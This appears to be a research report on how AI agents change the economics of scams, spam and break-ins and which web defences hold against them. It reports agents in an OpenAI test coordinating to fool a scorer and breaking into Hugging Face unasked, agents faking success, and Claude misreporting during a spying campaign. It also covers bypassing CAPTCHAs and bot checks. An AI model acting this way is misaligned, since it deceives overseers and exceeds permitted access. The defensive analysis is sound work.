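Refusals were rarer in Squire's scam test, where the request looked more like ordinary selling. Only xAI's Grok refused in every conversation. Meta's Muse often warned the buyer instead, and Claude Opus usually agreed to take payment on delivery, so it removed the scam without refusing the task. A scammer would avoid these three models, since several others followed the instructions almost every time.

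Banning an account raises costs only if the operator can't replace it cheaply. If a new account costs $1 and survives long enough to buy $20 worth of tokens, bans add 5% to the effective token price. If it is banned after buying only 50 cents' worth, the effective price triples. Companies that host open-weight models can ban customers too, but nobody can withdraw a model that an operator has already downloaded.

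### Cash-out and decoys

Even if agents make conversation cheap, scammers still need a way to collect the money. Many use mule accounts, which are bank accounts belonging to other people, often recruited through fake job offers. Suppose a mule account costs $200 and receives 20 payments before the bank closes it. Each payment then costs $10 to collect, about 2,000 times the cost of a half-cent conversation. With 50 such accounts, the scammer can collect at most 1,000 payments, however many victims the agents persuade.

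Defenders can use models to find these accounts. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes a system that posed as a victim and exchanged 18,797 messages with real scammers in 2,638 conversations over five months. *The Imitation Game* (2025) describes another system that approached 53 sellers of illegal services across 98 groups on the messaging app Telegram to learn how the sellers operated.

In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) simulated scams in which both the scammer and the decoy victim were agents. The scammer looked for signs of a decoy and could leave at any time, while the decoy tried to keep the conversation going until it learned a mule account's details. Scamming became unprofitable once decoys made up 55–60% of targets. As decoys became more common, scammers also left sooner, so the share of decoys that obtained account details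 fell from 39% to under 4%.

The 55–60% threshold depends on how much a wasted conversation costs the scammer. The simulation deducts five points for each turn with a decoy and awards 100 for a payment, so ten wasted turns cancel half the points from a payment. In Squire's test, a conversation cost the seller about a hundredth of one per cent of the fee. If tokens were a scammer's only cost, decoys would have to outnumber paying victims by thousands to one to make the scam unprofitable. Wasting a scammer's time was a good defence when a person had to write the replies, but against an agent, a decoy does more damage by getting a mule account closed.

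Decoy computers work on a similar principle, by giving an intruder a fake system to explore. In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) propose judging decoys by how much they cost the attacker for each dollar the defender spends. They argue that small extra costs should deter mass attackers most, because each target is worth so little to them. Their changes cut the defender's cost per session by about 63%, but they haven't yet measured what the decoys cost attackers.

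## What have attackers done with AI agents so far?

The cost comparison suggests that an operator should pay for a language model to write, search or plan, and use scripts for the repetitive steps. AkiraBot, the best-documented spam campaign to use a model, worked this way.

### AkiraBot

SentinelOne's report *AkiraBot* (2025) is based on the bot operator's program files and logs. From September 2024, the bot filled in contact forms and chat windows on small companies' websites to advertise a service that promised them higher search rankings. 404 Media reports that the service cost about $30 a month and calls it a scam.

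AkiraBot used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write its messages. A script copied text from the target's website and sent it to the model with a template, and the model returned a short pitch that mentioned what the company did. Ordinary software did everything else. It worked through the list of targets, relayed the traffic through proxies, disguised the automated browser, bought CAPTCHA solutions when the disguise failed, and submitted the pitch through a form on the website. Because the model didn't choose any of the steps, AkiraBot was a conventional bot rather than a language-model agent.

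The logs list more than 420,000 targeted websites. One set of logs, from January 2025, records over 80,000 successes and 11,000 failures, a success rate of about 88%. A success means that the bot recorded its message as delivered. Nobody knows how many website owners read the messages or paid.

Writing 420,000 messages would cost roughly $176 at GPT-4o-mini's listed prices, assuming each took 2,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. Buying a CAPTCHA solution for every site at $2 per thousand would cost another $840. Leaving out proxies and servers, the campaign would break even with 34 customers who each paid for one month, or about one per 12,000 websites. The model would cover its own cost if it brought in six extra customers.

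The varied wording may well have helped the messages get past spam filters, but there is no direct evidence. SentinelOne thinks it probably did, but doesn't compare the messages with ones from a fixed template. Storm had also varied its messages, without using a model. SentinelOne found a 2023 website comment that seems to come from the operator's templates, so the spamming probably began before the model was added.

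OpenAI disabled the operator's access key after SentinelOne reported the campaign. Every version of the bot had used one of the same two keys.

### From writing messages to choosing actions

Operators of fake social media accounts were early users of language models. In *Anatomy of an AI-Powered Malicious Social Botnet* (2023), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that seemed to use ChatGPT to write their posts, many of which promoted cryptocurrency websites. The accounts could be identified because they had posted the model's refusals, which included phrases such as "as an AI language model". A more careful operator would have removed the refusals, so the study can't show how common such networks were.

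By 2025, models were also choosing what fake accounts did. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that ran over 100 political accounts for paying clients. Claude wrote comments and decided whether an account should like, share or reply to a post, while other software operated the accounts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but nothing they posted went viral.

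Attackers have given agents more of the work in break-ins. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations. The agent helped the criminal break in, chose which files to take and studied the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

That November, Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made only a handful of important decisions. Claude mostly ran standard security tools, which did much of the scanning and testing. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret.

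Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a case where the model played a much smaller part. Russian military hackers used malware in Ukraine that prompted an open-weight model to write commands for collecting documents. The malware then ran those commands and sent the files to the hackers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam operation, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write job offers in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole. In a later report that year, OpenAI said it had acted against more than 40 networks since February 2024 and concluded that these networks were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster.

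These companies can see what people ask their models to do, so their reports contain details that outsiders rarely get. But they choose which cases to publish, and the reports also serve as advertising for how well they police their products. The companies can't see what attackers do with open-weight models run on other companies' computers.

### Warnings in autumn 2026

Individual cases can't show whether AI-assisted attacks are becoming more common. In autumn 2026, governments published three signs of an increase, some more firmly linked to AI than others.

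| Source | What it reports | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), 24 November | "A marked rise" since September | Direct: attackers used known agent software |
| Japan's privacy regulator, 1–16 October | 830 reports of unauthorised access | Weak: AI's role is an assumption |
| FBI, 5 December | Campaigns since at least October | Direct: the FBI describes the agent software and its traces |

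The British warning, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about software that lets an agent find and exploit weaknesses in an organisation's systems. Security teams originally used such software to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Agents work through them faster, more thoroughly and at low cost, but they also generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which makes current versions easy to detect.

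It is unclear when the rise began. On 22 September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). On 3 November, Martin still reported no corresponding rise in exploitation (*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the increase to September. Agents may have carried out a growing share of attacks without much change in the total, or victims may have taken weeks to report them, but it is hard to tell without a count.

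CrowdStrike, a security company, is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the agent to find a way in, without explaining how. The agent found and exploited a well-known type of flaw in 90 minutes.

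The American warning, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that a presidential order requires the term. The FBI describes attackers who use ARTEX, a freely available agent platform, and similar software. It lists signs that an agent is at work, such as rapid changes to a failed request and immediate use of any password found.

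The FBI didn't name the government agencies that attackers had targeted or announce any arrests, according to Skinner. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but didn't say how many. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had not linked ARTEX to the large American computer outages of mid-November, although the FBI issued its first alert about ARTEX as the outages began.

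Figures are available for Japan, but their link to AI is weaker. *Double Trouble* (2026), by Nippon.com's staff, says the privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September and 1,256 for the whole previous financial year. The regulator received 830 reports in the first 16 days of October, or 52 a day, about five times September's rate.

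The Nippon.com article says that many of the breaches are "thought" to involve AI, but it doesn't say how many or how anyone could tell. It also notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, each of which may file a report. On 13 November, a breach at Plaid, which runs an information distribution service, affected about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If all of them filed reports, that attack alone would produce more than the 2,094 reports the regulator received from April to mid-October.

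The same article cites a survey by MM Research Institute that found 237 data breaches in November, including 52 at providers of cloud services for businesses, which had suffered fewer than ten a month until the summer. The survey is evidence that attacks increased, but the regulator's total probably exaggerates the increase in separate attacks.

Kobie (2026) reports that some security companies blame AI for more attacks than they can handle, while others don't see the same strain (*Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

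All three warnings are mainly about break-ins, so they say little about spam, fake accounts or advertising fraud.

### What counts as an "AI-driven" attack?

Thales reports a much larger increase than any of the governments does. It says the AI-driven attacks it blocked rose more than twelvefold, from 2 million a day in 2024 to 25 million a day in 2025.

The label "AI-driven" is misleading because the category seems to have consisted of unwanted traffic that used an AI company's name. Some of it came from real crawlers and some from impostors. Thales's 2025 report divided the earlier attacks by crawler name, and four names accounted for almost all of them: ByteDance's crawler (54%), Apple's (26%), Anthropic's (13%) and ChatGPT's page fetcher (6%). A simple script could therefore count as AI-driven if it used one of these names, while a criminal's AI agent might not count if it used an ordinary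 browser.

If Thales used a similar method in 2026, the increase mostly reflects more crawling, more impersonation and Thales's wider tracking of AI bots, and is weak evidence that criminals were using agents.

Even 25 million a day is modest for this kind of traffic. Akamai counted an average of about 529 million credential-stuffing attempts a day in 2020, before such agents existed. The two companies have different customers and count different things, but the comparison shows that a figure in the millions doesn't by itself mean that AI now dominates this traffic.

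DataDome reports that AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months. A customer's own assistant also has to visit a login page to check an order or change a booking, so wider use of assistants would raise this count even if there were no attacks.

Growth in ordinary use alone could explain the increase. HUMAN Security reported that agent traffic rose nearly 80-fold in 2025, which is about ninefold every six months. If agent use kept growing at that pace and the same share of requests went to login pages, agents' login requests would rise slightly more than DataDome reports. This is only a rough check, because the companies and periods differ. Credential stuffing at DataDome's customers also stayed flat, which is hard to reconcile with a large wave of attacks by agents.

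The share of failed logins would be more informative. Credential stuffing usually fails more than 99 times in 100, while an AI assistant logging in for an account's owner normally has the right password. If most AI logins succeeded, most of them would probably be legitimate.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Nobody had told them to break in. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, examine what had happened. They published their report as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

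OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate environment. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages in a shared system that the agents used to install software. More than 50 agents joined within hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

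Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they began looking for ways to fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and the main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part.

The agents divided up the work without a human manager. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of their work. Nine of the 30 agents that the researchers picked at random had received work directly or indirectly from this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

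An unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%, according to the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of model access. They had more than a thousand very long records to read and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour and could remove confidential information from the report, though the researchers say the report omits nothing else important to their conclusions.

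The incident shows that hundreds of agents can organise a long project among themselves, work that would otherwise take up an operator's time. It differed from a criminal bot farm in that nobody planned the attack or tried to make money from it, and OpenAI paid for the computing. The agents also had similar tasks and faced the same obstacle, which gave them a reason to cooperate that specialists in a criminal market don't have.

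The agents put enormous effort into appearing to succeed at tasks they couldn't complete, which could also be a problem for criminals who use them. A bot farm's agents might report accounts they hadn't opened or victims they hadn't contacted. The money coming in would be a more reliable check than the agents' reports, but the operator would still have to pay for the tokens.

### Which predictions have held?

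The best-supported prediction is that attackers would divide the work between models and scripts. AkiraBot used a model only for writing. The FBI found scripts on the attackers' servers that tested passwords through proxies, even though the attackers also had agents. The FBI's warning doesn't say who wrote those scripts, so it isn't evidence of whether agents have made custom software cheaper.

Good evidence also supports the prediction that refusals and bans would mostly push attackers to other models. The NCSC says attackers use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. According to Johnson, CrowdStrike's analyst told a conference that many groups manage with older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

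The prediction about small targets has weaker support. The NCSC's account of agents finding long-neglected weaknesses fits the idea that cheaper searching makes more organisations worth attacking, but none of the warnings compares the size of these victims with that of earlier ones. A criminal's use of Claude to set ransoms shows that a model can help an attacker earn more from stolen data, but this is only one case.

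There is surprisingly little evidence about scam conversations, where the analysis predicted the largest savings. The Cambodian operation used a model to write and translate, but nobody has published how many people such scammers approached, how many paid, or how many workers the model replaced. To test this prediction, researchers would need those figures from before and after a scam operation adopted AI.

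No published case shows agents replacing scripts in large-scale credential stuffing, and the trend among DataDome's customers is flat. Both findings fit the prediction that agents are too expensive for this work, but detection companies could miss an agent that behaves like an ordinary customer.

The effect on profits is also untested. AkiraBot's logs record the forms it submitted but not what it sold, and none of the other cases includes an operator's full costs and income. None of the cases shows whether the supply of mule accounts limits how much scammers can collect.

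## Which defences hold against AI agents?

An agent can read an unfamiliar page and work out what to click, so it can get past some defences that stop a script. Two experiments from 2026 tested how much this ability helps.

### Nine protected websites

Fayolle and colleagues built nine decoy websites with different defences, plus one with none. In January and February 2026 they sent 12 tools to the sites: three simple scrapers, three programs that control a browser from a script, and six language-model agents. Most of the agents had to submit a short form with a code that changed on every visit, which proved they had loaded the live page. The researchers also visited the sites themselves for comparison. They started 1,449 visits and obtained usable records for 1,383.

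Most of the agents were tested with more than one model or mode, making 16 versions in all. The table shows how many versions got through each defence, but not how reliably.

| Defence | Older tools that got through (of 6) | Agent versions that got through (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 5 | 16 |
| Blocking bots by the name they give | 5 | 16 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 (silent scoring) | 3 | 10 |
| Prosopo (a CAPTCHA) | 0 | 4 |
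| Anubis (proof of work) | 3 | 16 |
| Turnstile (Cloudflare's background check) | 0 | 14 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 6 | 13 |
| robots.txt, name blocking, Prosopo and Anubis | 0 | 4 |
| robots.txt, name blocking, Turnstile and free bot blocking | 0 | 10 |

Both combinations of defences stopped all the older tools. Adding three other defences to the Prosopo CAPTCHA stopped no additional agents, because every agent that could solve the CAPTCHA also got past the rest. Two agents that run on the user's own computer, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence with at least one model.

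Even so, the researchers could tell the agents apart from people and from each other. They trained software to use a visitor's fingerprints to identify the tool behind each visit, or to recognise a person. It was right 60% of the time using only the IP address, 45% using only the browser's opening message, and 93% using only the details that scripts collect inside the browser. With all three, it was right 99.3% of the time. Agents that ran in the cloud were the easiest to identify. The others shared an Internet connection with the human visitors and often sent the same opening message, so the software relied mainly on details inside the browser.

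"Stealth" modes often made agents easier to spot. One agent's ordinary cloud version made 2% of its visits from data-centre addresses, but its stealth version made 98% from them and failed two checks that the ordinary version passed. Another agent's stealth mode changed so many browser details that they contradicted each other.

The 99.3% figure probably overstates how well this would work on a real website. All the human visits came from two Linux computers, while a shop's customers use thousands of different devices. If the software wrongly flagged 0.7% of people as agents on a site where one visitor in 1,000 was an agent, it would raise seven false alarms for every agent.

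Much stronger models have appeared since the test, and they can probably solve more CAPTCHAs. A better model doesn't by itself change the browser's fingerprint, but developers can correct the details that reveal an agent. Several tools changed noticeably during the four months of the study.

### Trust that an attacker can reuse

The solver services that Ousat and colleagues tested had little trouble with visible puzzles, although one of the two that accepted a set of hard picture puzzles succeeded 58% of the time. Their success rates against reCAPTCHA v3, a silent check, averaged only 23% and ranged from 0% to 63%. Silent checks aren't always harder to pass, since all six services that offered to pass Turnstile, another silent check, did so every time.

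The weak results against reCAPTCHA v3 matter because it is common. The researchers looked for four widely used defences on about 350,000 home pages and found at least one on 35,786 of them. Two thirds of those pages used reCAPTCHA v3.

Silent scoring checks for signs that a visitor is an ordinary, established user. Millions of honest people must be able to show these signs, so an attacker can usually acquire them too. Ousat and colleagues found that once an agent had them, reCAPTCHA v3 added no measurable cost per attempt (c). The cost of getting past the defence had become part of the operator's fixed cost (F).

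As with phone codes, the cost per attempt depends on how long the trust lasts. If an operator spends $20 to acquire trust and uses it for 10,000 attempts, the $20 adds 0.2 cents to each attempt, the same as a CAPTCHA solution at $2 per thousand. If the website withdraws its trust after 100 attempts, the $20 adds 20 cents to each.

Ousat and colleagues advise websites to tie trust to something an attacker can't easily move, such as a particular device. They also recommend treating a solved puzzle as weak evidence that the visitor is human, and checking that each solution belongs to the request it came with, so that nobody can use it twice.

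### When customers send an agent

A website that could detect every agent might still not want to block them all, because some work for its customers. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Amazon chose to block Meta's shopping and browsing agent, Muse. It also reports that Walmart, although a partner, accidentally blocked agents with its checks for human visitors.

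*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the traffic a large telecoms company received from one welcome AI agent. The traffic began in September, the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent, and grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, completed the second login step, checked bills and put phones in shopping baskets while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

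A browser update revealed that one operator was running all of the traffic. The telecoms company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but this traffic switched almost completely within 48 hours. The security company Cequence judged the agent automated but harmless, and the telecoms company let it continue.

In October, attackers posed as a popular AI agent in a credential-stuffing operation against an online marketplace. They made 414,210 visits in one week, all to the sign-in page, and every visit returned an error. That was about one and a half times all the genuine agent traffic Cequence counted across five industries that week. At the earlier estimate of 0.3 cents an attempt, the operation would have cost around $1,240.

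Copying an agent's name is easy, and other attackers do it too. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a scanner that used the names of 32 AI bots while searching websites for exposed passwords and private keys.

Real AI agents have made it more useful for malicious bots to pose as AI bots. A crawler only needs to read pages, so a website could safely refuse any AI bot that tried to submit a form. But an agent that books hotels has to submit forms. Websites that want its business must allow this, and impostors can exploit the same permission, according to research by the security company Radware in TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed*.

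### Agents that sign their requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets a website check whether a request really comes from the agent it names. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

1. The company running the agent creates a pair of keys like a passkey's and publishes the public one on its own website.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, and the request says where to find the public key.
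3. The site fetches the public key, keeps a copy for later visits, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site applies whatever rules it has set for that agent, such as a limit on requests.

A valid signature shows only that the sender holds a key published at that web address. Meunier and Major point out that it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. A criminal can also publish keys and sign requests, then move to a new address after a site blocks the old one. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, likewise objects that knowing who a visitor is doesn't tell a site whether to let them in.

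Signatures can still stop impersonation, but only if the real agent signs every request, because otherwise an unsigned request might be real. If the agent in the marketplace case had signed all its requests, the site could have rejected every unsigned request made under its name.

Adoption of signed requests is still partial. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, while Google signs only some and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October, but DataDome still saw relatively few signed ones at the end of the month (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). The security company Arkose Labs found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions at its customers between July and September carried no verified identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions,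 Arkose says*).

Signatures also have a similar problem to shared IP addresses, because a website can identify the agent but not the person it is acting for (Cloudflare (2026), in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*). If one of an agent's million users makes it test stolen passwords, blocking the agent would also block the other 999,999. One proposal is for the agent to send a scrambled user identifier, so that the site can block one account (Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*).

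Such an identifier could harm privacy, because sites that received the same one could combine their records of what a person had done. Giving each site a different identifier would avoid this. Meunier and Major's draft doesn't identify users, and it recommends that keys represent a company or service, not a person.

Another worry is that websites will start to refuse unsigned requests, which would shut out small developers and people with unusual browsers. According to the draft, a missing signature reveals nothing about the sender and is no reason to treat a request differently. The draft also lets anyone with a web address publish keys without asking permission. But Cloudflare requires operators to register with it before it counts their bots as verified, and Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites use Cloudflare. An open standard lets other companies check signatures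 too, but one company can still have a large say in which bots get in.

### Devices that vouch for themselves

Device attestation is a signed statement that a request comes from a genuine, unmodified device. A security chip in the phone or computer holds a key that the device's owner can't copy. When a website or app requires proof, the device uses this key to show the manufacturer, or another company the website trusts, that it is genuine. That company then issues a token, which the device passes to the website or app. A bot operator can't easily fake this on a rented server, because the server has no such chip.

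Apple and Google already offer attestation to app developers. Since 2022, Apple devices have been able to give websites tokens that replace some CAPTCHAs. Cequence sells a version that asks suspicious visitors for a fingerprint or face check, according to Compare the Cloud's *Cequence Launches Behavioural Bot Detection and Biometric Verification Built for Agentic AI*. The visitor's device confirms that somebody passed the check, and the fingerprint or face data stays on the device.

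Attestation does little against an agent running in its owner's browser, because the device is genuine. The same is true of phone farms, which use real handsets. A fingerprint check slows the farms, but one worker could register the same finger on a hundred phones.

The main benefit comes from limiting how much each device can do. Suppose a phone costs $60 and lasts two years. If a website allows one new account per phone per day, the phone adds about eight cents to the cost of each account, roughly the price of a verification code for a large social network. If the website allows only one a month, the phone adds $2.50.

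Such limits are hard to combine with privacy, because somebody has to recognise the device when it returns. Apple's system reduces this problem by letting Apple check the device without learning which website requested the check, and by giving the website a token that doesn't identify the device. The system can still limit how many tokens each device gets, but the website has to trust other companies to enforce the limit.

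Attestation can also exclude people with old phones, modified devices or less common operating systems. It lets a few manufacturers decide which devices and browsers count as trustworthy. Google proposed a similar system for web browsers in 2023 and dropped it after critics raised these objections. A website can reduce the harm by using attestation only to let people skip a CAPTCHA. People without a supported device can then still get access by spending a few seconds on the CAPTCHA.

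### Proving that an account belongs to a person

*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, proposes a credential that lets its holder prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. It might do this in person or with a passport. The credential then stays on the applicant's phone.

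When a website asks for proof, the phone uses cryptography to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also creates a pseudonym that is always the same on that website but different everywhere else. The website can therefore limit each person to one account and keep out people it has banned, but neither the website nor the issuer can match the pseudonym with the person's activity on other sites.

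This would raise costs for account merchants, who can now buy a phone code for about ten cents. A merchant who wanted 1,000 accounts on a site that allowed one per person would need 1,000 people's credentials. If each credential cost $10, the total would be $10,000, compared with $100 for phone codes. Some people would sell or rent their credentials, and thieves would steal others. Corrupt staff at an issuer could also create extra ones, as the sales agent in India allegedly did when he activated extra SIM cards with customers' fingerprints.

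The owner of a personhood credential can let an agent use it, so the credential doesn't show that a person is at the keyboard. Adler and colleagues see this delegation as a benefit, because a website could check that an agent is acting for a real person. The website can then limit each person's accounts and ban the owner of an agent that misbehaves, but it still has to decide what agents may do.

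The strongest objection is probably that credentials could exclude people. Someone without identity papers might not be able to get one, and a government could refuse one to a critic. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, so that no single organisation decides who can take part online. This weakens the limit on accounts, since someone with credentials from five issuers could open five, but a merchant needs far more. People may also doubt that the system keeps them anonymous, especially if a website asks for their name as well.

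Personhood credentials were still uncommon in 2026. The best-known working system is World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which scans people's eyes to prevent them from enrolling twice. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there in March 2024. *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) reports that Cloudflare is working with browser makers on a protocol to verify legitimate visits by people and agents. To work as a personhood credential system, the protocol would also need to limit how many credentials each person can get.

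### Limits that apply to everyone

Some older defences work equally well against people, scripts and agents. One is a passkey, provided the account no longer accepts a password. Another is limiting how much damage a visitor can do after logging in.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer before important actions, receipts, and a way to undo mistakes. Cequence gives similar advice, according to Pogorelec, and suggests reserving extra checks for payments and account changes. In Cequence's sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% only read pages or compared products, so most would never trigger these checks.

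Suppose a thief can immediately spend $200 from each account that credential stuffing opens. At the earlier estimate of $1.15 per opened account, this is very profitable. But suppose the shop allows only one $20 order from a new device, and holds the order for a day while alerting the account's owner. If owners cancel 19 of every 20 fraudulent orders, the thief makes an average of $1 per account, which is less than the $1.15 it cost to open.

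A confirmation request has to reach the customer. An agent that controls the customer's browser may be able to click "yes" there, so a message to a separate phone is safer. Confirmation also won't stop a scam victim who believes the scammer's story. A delay may work better in that case, because it gives the victim's family or bank time to notice.

Websites can also respond to a visitor's behaviour without working out whether the visitor is a person or a program. Every login in the marketplace's 414,210 visits failed, which wouldn't happen with real customers, so the marketplace didn't need to know whether the visits came from an agent. Cequence says it used behaviour to block 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at another company in a month, about 82% of which had looked too human to set off conventional bot detection. Cequence sells this kind of analysis, and the figures don't show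 how many real customers it blocked by mistake.

These limits protect accounts and money better than they protect public pages. A scraper doesn't need to log in or pay, so a website can cap only the number of requests, which an operator can spread over thousands of IP addresses. A site can also hold a new account's first reviews for a few days, but that doesn't stop a merchant who is willing to wait.
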